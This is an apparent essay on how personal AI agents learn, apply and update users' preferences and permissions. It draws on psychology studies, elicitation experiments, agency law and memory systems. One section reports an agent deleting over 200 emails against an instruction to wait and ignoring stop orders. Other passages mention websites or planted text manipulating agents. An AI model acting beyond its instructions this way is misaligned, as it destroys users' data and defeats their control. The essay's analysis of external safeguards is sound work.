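People can also be wrong about their reasons. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which 52 passers-by said which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, but nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the interviewer asked whether position had mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

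Nisbett and Wilson argue that people explain their choices with general theories about what usually influences such choices, and are right only when the theory happens to fit. As evidence, they note that people who had only read about several experiments made predictions that closely resembled the participants' mistaken explanations. If they are right, someone who always books the first hotel on the list may sincerely tell an agent that she chose it for its location.

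The experiment has well-known weaknesses, some of which Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged. Participants may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. People might also do better if they knew beforehand to watch how they decide. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics confuse the process of deciding with its causes. On this view, a shopper could know that she compared the fabrics and settled on the last one without knowing why it seemed better.

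The shoppers' mistake may not matter much for a personal agent. Their explanations left out a real cause of their choices, but that cause was a bias toward whatever was on the right, and few of them would want an agent to copy it. An agent that followed their stated reasons rather than their behaviour would look for good stockings, which is presumably what they wanted.

### Reporting what mattered

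Newer evidence is more favorable to introspection. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people choose 100 times between two homes to rent. The homes differed in nine features, such as size, kitchen quality and traffic nearby. Participants then said how much weight they had given each feature, and the researchers compared these answers with the weights that best explained their choices.

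The average correlation between the two was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of people choosing homes, and 0.57 in a third study about films. About half of the people choosing homes relied on a single feature, which is easy to report, but the averages for homes were still 0.75 and 0.82 without them. The researchers also asked 147 decision scientists to predict the result for homes. Their average guess was 0.44, and only three guessed as high as 0.80.

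*Parental rights or parental wrongs* reports that earlier studies typically found correlations of 0.40 to 0.70 between weights measured in different ways. Morris and colleagues think older research underestimated people because it assumed that everyone weighs all the features. In their own studies, only 40% of participants did so, and the rest used shortcuts.

Other people, who saw all of a participant's choices and earned a bonus for accuracy, estimated the weights less well. Their estimates had an average correlation of about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films. An agent could do better than these observers by calculating the weights from the 100 choices, as the researchers did. But few people will give an agent 100 varied choices of the same kind, and it can get much of the same information by asking them for nine answers.

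The task was easier than instructing an agent, though. Participants knew from the start that they should pay attention to how they chose, and they described choices they had just made. They also had a list of the nine features instead of having to think of them. The studies didn't test context-dependent rules, such as caring about traffic only when the children are staying.

Accuracy also varied from near perfect to worse than chance, and people's ratings of their own insight didn't predict it. So an agent can't tell whose explanations to trust by asking people how well they know themselves.

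### Volunteering a rule and recognising one

The list of features matters because people can recognise a rule they didn't think to mention. A man describing who may use his passwords might forget his sister, who has shared his Netflix account for years. If the agent asks, "Does anyone in your family use any of these?", he will think of her.

Prompting can also lead some people to accept an explanation that isn't true of them, as apparently happened in another of Nisbett and Wilson's experiments. They had 81 students memorise word pairs such as "ocean–moon", then asked them to name a detergent, among other things. The pairs raised the frequency of related answers, such as "Tide", from 10% to 20%. Asked to explain their answers, the students almost never mentioned the pairs. They gave other reasons, such as that their mother used Tide. When asked specifically about the pairs, about a third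 agreed that the pairs had probably had an effect. But for some words, many more students reported an influence than the pairs could have influenced.

People can even defend a choice they never made. In *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013) repeated an experiment from *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006). Participants chose the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenter sometimes secretly handed them the photo they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. In the original experiment, participants noticed only 27.5% of these swaps. Someone may likewise say "yes" when an agent shows them a draft rule and asks "Is this right?", even if the rule doesn't match how they make choices.

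In the repeat, 30 students noticed 33% of the swaps under similar conditions, but 80% when a guided interview came before the second look at the photo. The interviewer asked them to go back to the moment of choosing and describe what they looked at first and what happened next, but never asked why they had chosen a face. The 80% includes swaps that students identified only later, sometimes after hearing about the trick. With the interview, they noticed 32% immediately, compared with 10% without it. The interviewer knew which photos were swapped, which could have influenced the result.

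The interviews took 17 to 45 minutes for choices that had taken about three seconds, so an agent can't copy the whole method, but it can copy the style of question. It can ask, "You left your door open when you went out on Tuesday. What was going on?" This prompts the person to remember what happened rather than offer a theory, as they might if asked, "Why do you leave your door open?"

People may recognise a draft rule based on their behaviour about as well as one in their own words. In *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions*, 32 British family doctors tried to pick out their own prescribing policy from a set that included other doctors' policies. They did no better with policies they had stated than with policies inferred statistically from their decisions, though this could also mean that they recognised neither very well. When a person's stated and inferred policies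 conflict, Rakow (2014), in *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery*, warns against assuming that the person lacks insight, because the statistics or the questioning may be at fault. An agent that notices such a conflict should therefore ask about it before overruling what the person said.

### What each method asks of the person

The main ways of getting people to express their preferences divide the work between person and agent differently:

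| Method | What the person has to do | Likely weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Writing instructions | Think of the relevant situations and put a rule into words | Exceptions that don't come to mind are missing |
| Answering an interview | Describe habits and wishes in reply to questions | Topics that the interviewer doesn't raise are missing |
| Judging concrete cases | Say what the agent should do in one situation | Covering a whole policy can take many cases |
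| Correcting a draft rule | Notice what is wrong with someone else's wording | People may agree too quickly |

An agent can combine the last two methods. It proposes a rule, looks for a case where the rule gives an odd answer, asks the person about that case, and revises the rule.

Suppose Kearns's agent controls an electronic lock on his office door, and proposes to lock it whenever he leaves. This would be odd if he were only going to the printer down the hall while his colleagues were at their desks, so the agent asks about that case. He tells it to leave the door open. Two simple revisions fit his answer: leave the door open when he stays nearby, or leave it open when people he trusts are on the floor. The agent should next ask about cases where these two rules disagree. His answers here are invented, but they fit what he writes about his habits:

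| Case | Rule 1: open if he stays nearby | Rule 2: open if trusted people are there | His answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printer at 3 p.m., colleagues at their desks | Open | Open | Open |
| Lunch across town, colleagues at their desks | Lock | Open | Lock |
| Printer at 9 p.m., nobody else on the floor | Open | Lock | Lock |
| Going home, nobody else on the floor | Lock | Lock | Not asked |

Each rule gets one case wrong. A rule that requires both conditions gets all three right, so the agent adopts it and looks for a case that would break it, such as one where contractors are working on the floor or exam papers are on the desk. The agent can stop when the remaining cases are too rare or too harmless to justify another question. It should keep the answered cases with the rule so it can check later revisions against them.

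The person only has to judge one situation at a time, as he does every day, and the agent does the generalising. A language model's generic common sense can help by suggesting complications like the contractors. But a short description of a situation may leave out something that would matter in real life. If he has never thought about exam papers, he may also be forming a preference as he answers, and the wording of the question could influence it.

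### GATE, an early test

Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, tested whether a language model could do this kind of questioning. They called the approach generative active task elicitation, or GATE. In their framework, a good method keeps the following sum as low as possible, on average over users:

*α* × *C*(*s*) + *β* × *A*(*f*, *f̂*)

*s* is everything the person has told the system, and *C*(*s*) is the effort of telling it. The function *f* maps situations to the person's own answers, *f̂* is the system's estimate of *f* based on *s*, and *A* measures how much the two disagree. The weights *α* and *β* set how much effort and errors count. Because effort counts, a three-hour interview that captured somebody's policy perfectly could score worse than five good questions.

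The study had 388 participants and covered three topics: which online articles a person would like to read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses a website should accept. Each participant spent up to five minutes conveying their preferences by one method. Some wrote a paragraph. Others judged invented cases from GPT-4 or answered its yes-or-no or open-ended questions. In the article task, two further groups rated existing articles. GPT-4 then predicted each person's answers to new cases.

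GPT-4's questions led to better predictions than the written paragraphs in six or seven out of ten comparisons, depending on the measure. Yes-or-no questions did better than the paragraphs in all three subjects, though the difference for stealing bread was not statistically significant. Participants generally found answering questions no more demanding than writing, and often less so. The questions didn't noticeably change people's preferences, since people who had talked to GPT-4 judged the new cases much like those who had written a paragraph.

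For email addresses, predictions were slightly less accurate with the written paragraphs than with no information about the person. The difference could be due to chance, but some people's rules didn't match their judgements. One participant wrote that an address should end in ".com or co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu", so the written rule was too narrow.

With only 20 to 30 people for each method and subject, the study can't reliably rank the three kinds of questions. GPT-4 was also a much weaker interviewer than today's models. A more important limitation for personal agents is that GPT-4 made its predictions from the whole conversation, so participants never saw a rule they could check or correct.

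Language models can write such rules, as TidyBot's model did from a few examples and TellOnce did from users' corrections. But longer interviews don't always help. The two-hour interviews in the Stanford study didn't improve predictions of how people would play economic games.

### Ten-minute interviews and 186 deals

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market in which agents traded for people based on short interviews. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agents should behave. The answers became the agents' instructions. The agents then traded on Slack without consulting anyone, and the employees later exchanged the real goods. The agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

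Participants were broadly satisfied, and 46% said they would pay for such a service. They were already inclined to like it, since they had volunteered for their employer's experiment and each received $100 to spend.

Some of them stated quite subtle norms in these few minutes. One wanted his agent to seem "nice and not a haggler" because the other traders were his coworkers, which is a rule, a context and a reason in one sentence. But another agent bought its principal the exact snowboard he already owned. Anthropic saw this partly as a sign of how accurately Claude had modelled his taste, but it also shows how easily an interview can miss a detail that seems too obvious to mention. A test case such as "If I find the board you already have at a good price, should I buy it?" would probably have revealed it.

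Instructions about how to bargain made little difference to the results. Sellers who wanted aggressive bargaining got about $6 more per item, but almost entirely because their asking prices were higher. They were not significantly more likely to sell their items, and aggressive buyers didn't pay less. Claude could follow instructions about style, though. One employee asked his agent to talk like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, and it did so throughout its negotiations.

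This fits a remark in Kearns's Amazon Science essay that people will have to tell a bargaining agent what they are willing to pay, "not in fuzzy terms". An asking price of $60 determines how the agent should respond to a $40 offer, whereas "negotiate hard" leaves that open. The evidence is limited because participants chose their own instructions and a group of 69 is too small to rule out a modest effect. Anthropic also mentions a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra, who found that people's prompting strategies do affect how well their agents perform.

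Anthropic ran the market four times, and only one run led to real exchanges. In two of the others, it secretly gave each participant a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5 instead of the stronger Claude Opus 4.5. Opus agents closed about two more deals per person than Haiku agents. They also sold the same item for $2.68 more and bought it for $2.45 less, when the median price was $12. One broken bike sold for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku.

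People hardly noticed, rating the fairness of the two models' deals almost identically (4.05 and 4.06 on a scale where 4 is perfectly balanced). Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus run's results and 11 preferred the Haiku run's, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They could at least compare the results of all four runs, whereas a person with one agent normally sees only one result. Satisfaction is therefore weak evidence that an agent has understood its instructions or carried them out well.

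### Is articulation the bottleneck?

Kearns is right that people have trouble writing down a complete policy. The participant who forgot ".edu" couldn't do it even for email addresses. But much of the trouble is thinking of the relevant features and exceptions, and an agent can do part of that work. People reported their priorities well when Morris and colleagues gave them a list of features, and in GATE, asking people questions often worked better than having them write from scratch. However, these experiments covered small, well-defined subjects. None asked people for a policy covering all their accounts, money and messages, let alone one precise enough for software to enforce.

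Kearns's claim that articulation is the *primary* difficulty is more doubtful, at least for current agents. In VitaBench 2.0 and AdaptArena, agents failed many tasks even when they had the user's true preferences. Some of these failures were ordinary mistakes in using apps and websites. Such mistakes can't explain the failures in PairPref, where models had the preference and only needed to write an answer, but usually applied the preference even where it didn't belong.

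More detailed rules would prevent some of these errors. The man who likes mouth-numbingly spicy noodles could add "unless I'm sharing". But he is unlikely to think of an exception for a companion with hiccups until it comes up, so his agent will still have to work out some exceptions.

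## What should a delegated task specify, and what can be left to the agent?

Suppose a consultant tells her agent, "Book my trip to New York for the client meetings on 12 and 13 May, and get two theatre tickets for the evening of the 12th." A good human assistant could start work at once, although the request leaves out the airport, the hotel, the play, the price and the credit card. Even if the consultant added all of these, she still might not have said what to do if the client cancels or the only seats left are behind a pillar.

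An instruction that covered everything would be what economists call a complete contingent contract, which specifies the agent's reward for every action in every possible situation. Even an order for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday leaves open what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) explains why people can hardly ever write a complete contract. They can't foresee every situation, and thinking through the unlikely ones often takes more effort than it saves. Some conditions, such as whether a hotel is quiet, are hard to describe or check. People also leave details open on purpose because they expect to know more later.

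The details an instruction includes can make its gaps worse. In his Amazon Science essay, Kearns imagines telling an agent to get the best deal possible, as long as the flight is nonstop, leaves in the morning and has an aisle seat. An agent that took this literally might save $15 by flying to an airport two hours from the city. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) quotes computer scientist Stuart Russell's warning that AI systems often push whatever the instruction omits to an extreme. Economists have found that rewarding the measurable part of a job less strongly can help, for example by not tying teachers' pay to test scores. By the same logic, asking for a reasonable price may produce a better trip than asking for the lowest one.

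People manage with incomplete contracts because they share norms. In Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's main example, a robot gets a reward for each box it carries across a room. If a vase stands in its path, the robot knocks it over, because its reward doesn't depend on vases. A person with the same contract walks around the vase. She knows she might have to pay for it and would feel ashamed if she broke it, so she treats "don't break things" as an implied term. She can also tell when the term doesn't apply, such as when injured people urgently need the medical supplies in the boxes.

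Language models have since learned a great deal about such norms from text, so a current model would probably avoid the vase. Shared norms fill only some of the gaps, though. An agent can infer from them that it shouldn't buy stolen tickets for anyone, but not whether this consultant would rather see a musical or a tragedy. A personal agent needs to learn both a community's norms and an individual's preferences, which Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield treat as separate research problems.

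### What a human agent may do

Under the legal rule in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), a human agent has authority for an act if the agent reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants it. This includes acts that nobody mentioned but the task requires. In Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025), for example, an agent who has to drive a package across the country may buy petrol on the principal's behalf.

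If the agent knows what the principal means by a phrase, it should use that meaning. Otherwise, it should read the phrase as a reasonable person in the same position would. For example, if the consultant asks for "a decent hotel" and her assistant knows she means one with a gym, the assistant should book one with a gym, even though most people mean something else.

*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) describes a less obvious case. At 3 p.m., a boss hands an assistant an urgent document that must reach an office 250 miles away by 9 the next morning, then picks up the phone before the assistant can ask anything. The assistant pays $150 for FedEx, although UPS would have cost $100 and the postal service $75. Desai and Riedl think the assistant probably had the authority to do this, given the urgency and the lack of other instructions. The answer might be different if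 the boss had complained about courier bills the week before.

Authority to do a task doesn't include authority to agree to every term that comes with it. In an Open Casebook exercise, Adam has to buy gaming books for Paul. The seller, who bullied Paul at school, adds a clause that takes away Paul's right to a trial over the bullying. Adam has authority to buy the books but not to agree to the clause. The exercise draws on a real case, in which a court held that a tax and estate lawyer had no authority to sign an arbitration agreement in a hospital admission form. An AI agent that clicks "I agree" on every website could easily accept terms it has no authority to accept.

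An instruction can also lapse without anyone withdrawing it. DeMott (2015) explains in *Defining agency and its scope* that an agent must interpret instructions in light of the principal's present wishes. If the client cancels the meetings on Monday, the agent shouldn't book the flights on Tuesday. The agent also owes the principal loyalty, so, as Kolt points out, the principal doesn't have to list every prohibition. For example, the consultant doesn't have to forbid the agent from choosing a hotel for the commission it pays.

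These rules don't apply directly to software. Kleinberger (2011) writes in a law textbook that a computer program can't be an agent in the legal sense, and *AI Agents and the Law* (Desai and Riedl, 2025) notes that a legal agent agrees to the principal's control, which software does not. The paper therefore uses agency law as a list of goals to meet and harms to avoid. The list is good, but the word "reasonable" leaves a lot open. An AI agent has to decide whether its belief is reasonable before it acts, while a court can judge an assistant's belief afterwards.

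### Sorting the instructions for a trip

The consultant can't write a complete contract, but she can sort her instructions by how firmly the agent should follow them:

| Part | The New York trip |
|---|---|
| Goal | Arrive rested and on time for the meetings; have a good evening on the 12th |
| Hard limits | Spend no more than $2,500 in total; don't cancel any existing booking |
| Defaults | Direct flight, aisle seat, hotel near the client for up to $300 a night |
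| Matters to refer back | Which card to use for the theatre; what to do if the client suggests dinner that evening |
| Disclosure | Give each company or person only what they need for their part of the trip |

Knowing the goal helps the agent adapt when the plan fails. If a storm grounds all flights on 11 May, an agent that knows about the meetings can book a train, but one that has only a flight number can't tell whether to book a train or a flight two days later.

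To tell a hard limit from a default, the consultant can imagine a case where following the instruction turns out badly. Suppose a conference fills the city, and the cheapest suitable hotel costs $320. If $300 is a default, the agent pays the extra $20 and tells her. If it is a hard limit, she may end up in a suburb an hour away. She would probably rather pay the $20, so the price should be a default. A hard limit makes sense only where she would rather the task fail than have the agent break it.

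Kearns gives the choice of card as an example of a question worth asking. The answer depends on who the second ticket is for. The work card is probably right if the ticket is for the client, but she should pay for the evening herself if it is for a friend. The agent can ask, "Who is coming with you?", and the answer will also help it choose the play. If it can't reach her and the seats are selling fast, it should use her personal card, because she can claim the money back from her employer later, whereas charging a private evening to the work card could get her into trouble.

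She can have the agent draft the table from her earlier trips and ask her about a few awkward cases, such as the dinner with the client.

### Who may learn what

Disclosure is hard to specify because a fact can be fine to give to one recipient and wrong to give to another. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity explains why. In her view, privacy doesn't mean secrecy. It means that information flows according to the norms of its setting. Whether a flow is appropriate depends on whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and the terms on which it passes (for example, in confidence). For the trip, the norms might look like this:

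| Recipient | Appropriate | Inappropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | Her passport number | Her savings |
| Theatre | That she needs an aisle seat | The knee operation that is the reason |
| Client | When she arrives and where she is staying | Which other clients she is visiting |
| Employer | Receipts for the flight and hotel | Who went to the theatre with her, if she paid for it |

Changing one feature can make an appropriate flow of information inappropriate. For example, the airline may use her passport number for border checks but shouldn't sell it to an advertiser, and the theatre has no reason to have it.

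Agency law covers part of this, because an agent may not pass on confidential information for its own purposes or a third party's. But an agent can also break a norm while trying to help its principal. It might tell the client about the knee operation to explain why the principal would like a ground-floor meeting room.

Contextual integrity identifies what a norm depends on, but people can still disagree about the norm itself. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied such differences in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*. They asked 205 people in the United States to imagine training a future assistant and answer 20 questions about which data it could share with which tools. For each item, participants could choose "always", "yes, but ask me next time", "no, but ask me next time" or "never".

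Their answers depended strongly on the setting. They chose "always" for 56% of requests about entertainment but only 22% of those about finance. Even "travel" was too broad a category to predict their answers well. They chose "always" for 44% of travel requests involving a calendar but 18% of those involving cloud storage, where the assistant would fetch documents such as passport scans.

The participants largely agreed about some kinds of data, such as music history and hobbies, but split almost evenly over account credentials and employment details. An agent can therefore rely on shared norms for music history, but it has to know the individual's view on credentials.

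### Predicting a person's permissions

Wu and colleagues also tested whether an agent could predict these decisions instead of asking about each one. Their system gave a language model the person's earlier decisions, some demographic facts and their attitudes to AI and privacy. The system also added high-confidence predictions based on people who had made similar decisions.

The test covered 7,563 decisions by 181 of the participants. The system predicted 85.1% of the decisions correctly, compared with 69.3% for approving every request. With none of the person's earlier decisions to draw on, its accuracy was 66.9%, slightly worse than approving everything. With one to four earlier decisions, its accuracy rose to 77.7%.

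The system was much more accurate when it was confident (the figure for the other predictions follows from the rest of the table):

| Predictions | Share of requests | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| High confidence | 25.9% | 94.4% |
| Other | 74.1% | about 82% |
| All | 100% | 85.1% |

If the system acted only on its confident predictions, its error rate would fall from about 15% to under 6%, but the person would still have to make three-quarters of the decisions. At that rate, an agent that made 20 confident decisions a day would get about one wrong.

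A business trip requires some of the least predictable data. The system correctly predicted whether the person would share a travel destination 95.5% of the time, but this fell to 75.9% for an itinerary, 71.4% for a driving licence number and 59.1% for payment details. It was usually too strict with payment details, refusing 87.5% of the requests that the person would have allowed.

Accuracy also varied between people, averaging 97.6% for the best-predicted fifth of participants and 69.7% for the worst-predicted fifth. One participant was generally willing to share data about travel and health but not about shopping or finance. The system was right about this person only 49.0% of the time, probably because it applied their decisions in one area of life to another.

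The test probably makes the problem look easier than it is, because it included only "always" and "never" answers. More than half of participants' answers about data a task needed were "ask me next time", and an agent has to recognise those cases too.

People's decisions are also an imperfect standard. When participants wrongly thought a task needed a piece of data, they agreed to share it 78% of the time. A system that predicted these decisions perfectly would share the unneeded data too. Predicted permissions may be good enough for some defaults, but they are a poor basis for hard limits.

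### The inbox that an agent deleted

An agent can also lose track of a limit that its principal has stated clearly. In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, was using the open-source agent OpenClaw to sort her email. According to TechBriefly (2026), she asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, and told it not to act until she said so. The agent had worked well on a small test inbox for weeks, but it deleted more than 200 emails from her real inbox without her approval.

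Yue posted screenshots of herself ordering the agent to stop (Krebs on Security, 2026). The orders had no effect, and she had to run to the computer the agent was using. She said it felt "like I was defusing a bomb" (Fortune, 2026). The press reports agree on the main events, but they all rely on her own posts for both the events and their cause.

According to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, she explained that her real inbox was so large that the agent began to run out of room in its context window. She said the software then replaced the older part of the conversation with a summary, a process called compaction, and the summary left out her instruction to wait. As another precaution, she had removed all the instructions to "be proactive" that she could find, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents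 the keys to her emails*.

If her explanation is right, the model acted against her instruction because the instruction was no longer in the text it was reading, not because it decided to overrule her. The test inbox didn't reveal this problem, presumably because it was too small to trigger compaction. A long task can involve many compactions, so even a small risk adds up. If each compaction has a 98% chance of preserving an instruction, the instruction has only a 36% chance of surviving 50 of them.

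The harness could prevent this failure by putting every hard limit back into the prompt after each compaction. But a model can also break a rule that is in its prompt, as models often did in the TellOnce study, so enforcing an important limit should not depend on the model.

### Limits outside the model

Ordinary software can check each action before it takes effect. For the consultant's trip, one permission rule might be:

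- allow a payment from the work card if the payee is an airline or a hotel, the payment is at most $1,500, the total so far stays under $2,500 and the date is before 14 May
- refuse all other payments from that card

If every payment has to pass this check, the work card is protected from a class of errors. For example, if a malicious website caused the model to try to buy a watch, the payment would fail. Desai and Riedl expect much of this protection to come from APIs, the interfaces through which one program requests services from another.

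The guarantee covers only what is in the rule. Without the limit on the total, for example, the agent could make ten payments of $1,500. The check also depends on correct facts, so it would allow the watch purchase if the payment system listed the jeweller as a hotel.

Permanent permissions usually allow more than any one task needs. A program can instead generate a policy for each task from the principal's request, before the agent reads any email or website. The policy for this trip could allow the agent to read the calendar for May and contact airlines, hotels and theatres, but not to delete email. If the agent can't change the policy, nothing it reads later can expand its permissions. Wu and colleagues mention similar earlier work that predicts from the user's instructions what an agent should do and which data it should use, then checks for departures from that prediction. But if a language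 model writes the policy, it has to predict what the task involves. If it leaves out taxi companies, the agent won't be able to book the consultant a taxi from the airport to her hotel.

Limited credentials let the outside service check what the agent is allowed to do. An email provider could give the agent a key that lets it read and label messages for one day, but not delete them. With such a key, Yue's agent could not have deleted any messages, even if it lost her instruction. She could also have cancelled the key from her phone, if the email service allowed it. The framework in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) would also let other parties, such as an airline, verify that an agent has authority to act for a particular person.

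A seller can also enforce a limit. Consumer Reports' *Empowering Consumers with Personal AI Agents* describes a spending limit agreed between a consumer and an online retailer. If the retailer doesn't apply the limit and an error occurs, the consumer can reverse the purchase under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that nearly all US states have adopted. Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* adds that, under the same law, people may be able to get out of an automated transaction if they had no chance to prevent or correct an error, even one they made themselves.

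All these methods determine which actions are possible, but the agent still has to choose among those actions. Suppose two hotels near the client both cost $290, and one is above a nightclub. Both pass every check, but only one is likely to leave the consultant rested for her meeting. She could add a rule about nightclubs, but then she would also need rules about building works, broken lifts and wedding parties. To exclude every bad choice, she would have to write a complete contract, which nobody can do.

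Tighter rules also block good choices. If the client moves the second meeting to Boston at short notice, a credential that works only for New York hotels will stop the agent from booking the user a room there. The agent would have to ask her for a new one, which is a minor inconvenience if she is awake but a bigger one if she is on a plane.

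## How does an agent keep up with a person who changes?

An agent can learn a preference correctly and still act wrongly a year later because the person no longer has it. This preference drift is hard to spot because a single observation that contradicts a stored preference can have several explanations.

Suppose the woman with the small son, who books aisle seats for work, takes an overnight flight to a meeting and books a window seat. She may have gone off aisle seats altogether. She may want a window whenever she has to sleep. Or she may have hoped to see the northern lights, just this once. Her later bookings can tell these explanations apart:

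| Explanation | Next daytime work flight | Next overnight work flight |
|---|---|---|
| Her preference has changed | Window | Window |
| She was in a new context | Aisle | Window |
| It was a one-off exception | Aisle | Aisle |

If she flies overnight only once a year, the agent will wait a long time for the evidence in the last column. It could instead ask her, "Is that just for this flight?" Until it knows, it should keep the aisle as the default and store the window booking with its circumstances.

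*CAPTURE* (Hossain, Shayoni and Morol, 2026) describes the same problem with statements. In its example, an agent has noted that its user likes detailed technical explanations, but in week six it reads that the user wants short summaries without code. The user may have become a manager, may want brevity only in team meetings, or may have been sarcastic after a long answer. An attacker could also have planted the sentence in a document that the agent read.

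The system can keep the old preference, add a new one, narrow the old one to a context, revise it, set the new claim aside until more evidence arrives, or ask the user. When the simulated user's context had changed, the system correctly narrowed the preference 71% of the time. A simpler memory that replaced any preference a new statement contradicted did so 4% of the time.

The system also lets beliefs fade at different speeds. Leaving aside a learned adjustment, it multiplies its confidence by *e*^(−*γt*), where *t* is the number of days since the last confirmation. The rate *γ* is 0.01 for stable preferences, 0.1 for those tied to a context and 0.5 for temporary goals. After nine days without confirmation, these beliefs keep 91%, 41% and 1% of their strength. The fastest rate seems sensible for a user who was in a hurry last week. But even a stable belief keeps less than 3% of its strength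 after a year without confirmation, which would be dangerous for a nut allergy.

### Changes that nobody mentions

People seldom announce that a preference has changed, so an agent may have to infer the change from events in their lives. In *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026), 160 people rated their everyday preferences repeatedly over 13 weeks. They also named new experiences they were planning and, for each one, six preferences it might affect. After 17.5% of the experiences that took place, between two and five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. Most of the experiences left most preferences roughly where they were, and some of the movement may be ordinary inconsistency.

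The researchers then tested 25 language models on simulated users with six months of conversations. In one case, a user who likes Socratic discussion becomes a chief executive and starts to prefer direct advice, without saying so. The models had to choose among five answers, and when a preference had changed, one of the wrong answers usually matched the old preference. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, was right 52.8% of the time. When the models were wrong about a changed preference, they picked the outdated answer 29.2% of the time on average, slightly more than the 25% expected if their errors had been spread evenly across the four wrong answers. Scores were low partly because the questions chosen were ones that five models had all failed without the conversations.

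Newer models had trouble even when they didn't have to search for the evidence. On 200 questions, GPT-6 Astra scored 27% and a version of Gemini 4 scored 58% after reading only the relevant conversations. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised these scores by 22 and 11 points, respectively.

Given the old preference and the conversation about the event, a majority of three annotators picked the intended new preference in 86.7% of 60 cases. But a language model had invented each event in the benchmark together with its effect. In real life, someone promoted to chief executive may still enjoy Socratic discussion, so an agent that notices the promotion has good reason to ask her whether her preference has changed, but not to rewrite its notes.

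### Kate's three drinks

*Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) describes PAHF, a system that relies on the person to reveal changes. Before acting, the agent searches its notes for a relevant preference, and asks a question if the request is ambiguous and the notes don't help. It then carries out the request using the notes and any answer. If the person corrects the result, the agent revises the closest note or adds a new one.

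In their example, Kate asks for her favourite drink. The agent has no notes about her, so it asks what that is, and she says cola. The next day she is sleepy and asks for a drink. The agent brings cola, and she tells it she prefers tea when she is sleepy. On the third day she is sleepy again, but when the agent brings tea, she says she now prefers coffee.

The agent asked a question only on the first day, because on the other two it was confident of the answer. It was wrong both times: on the second day it missed a context, and on the third it missed a change. To the agent, both were confident choices that turned out wrong, and it used Kate's wording to tell them apart.

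The researchers tested PAHF in a simulated home and office, where a robot fetched and put away objects for 40 users, and in a simulated shop with 20 users. The shopping agent chose one of three products or bought nothing, and a single unacceptable feature ruled a product out. GPT-4o ran the agent and also played the users, although in the shop a fixed program judged the purchases. Each test had four phases:

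1. The agent starts without notes and learns from questions, corrections or both.
2. It handles new requests from the same users without any feedback.
3. The users' preferences change, and the agent learns again with feedback.
4. It handles new requests under the changed preferences, again without feedback.

The changes were drastic. For example, one user had wanted herbal tea when drowsy, to rest, but now wanted an energy drink to stay awake. The table shows the share of correct choices in the second and fourth phases.

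| Agent | Robot, before change | Robot, after change | Shop, before change | Shop, after change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3% | 44.8% | 27.8% | 27.0% |
| Questions only | 54.1% | 35.7% | 34.4% | 56.0% |
| Corrections only | 67.9% | 68.3% | 38.9% | 66.9% |
| Both (PAHF) | 70.5% | 68.8% | 41.3% | 70.3% |

After the change, the robot that learned only from questions did worse than one without a memory. It had stopped asking because it had notes, but those notes were now wrong. Corrections accounted for most of PAHF's success, and questions added between 0.5 and 3.4 points. Questions also prevented many mistakes early in the first phase, which these figures don't include.

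In the shop, every agent with a memory scored higher after the change than before. This may be because the agents had more practice by then or because the new preferences were easier to learn, so we can't tell from the shop scores how much harm the change did.

The simulated users were also ideal teachers. They changed many preferences at once and responded to mistakes with usable corrections. In the shop, these corrections named the exact feature that was wrong.

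### What questions and corrections can achieve

Liang and colleagues prove two propositions that explain why an agent needs both kinds of feedback. They consider an agent that does *T* tasks for a person whose preferences switch at most *K* times.

The first proposition is about an agent that never asks what the person wants, because it thinks it knows, and that ignores corrections. Its expected number of mistakes grows in proportion to the number of tasks, *T*. In the proof, the person switches from one drink to another at a random time. Nothing the agent sees depends on when the switch happens, so its best plan is to serve the old drink for the first half of the tasks and the new one for the second half. It will still be wrong on a quarter of the tasks on average, or 250 of 1,000. An agent that updates its notes after the first correction makes at most one mistake per switch.

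In the second proposition, the person's preferences stay the same, but a share *γ* of the tasks are ambiguous. If the agent asks no questions, it has at least a fixed chance of error on each ambiguous task, so its mistakes grow in proportion to *γT*. Each well-chosen question with *m* possible answers reduces the chance of a wrong choice to at most 1/*m* of what it was, so after *k* such questions the chance is at most *m*⁻ᵏ.

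Together, these results limit the expected number of mistakes, up to a constant factor, to

*K* + *γT* × *m*⁻ᵏ

For 1,000 tasks with five switches, 20% ambiguous tasks and four possible answers to each question, the formula gives:

| Questions per ambiguous task | Questions in total | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 + 200 = 205 |
| 1 | up to 200 | 5 + 50 = 55 |
| 2 | up to 400 | 5 + 12.5 = 17.5 |
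| 3 | up to 600 | 5 + 3.1 = 8.1 |

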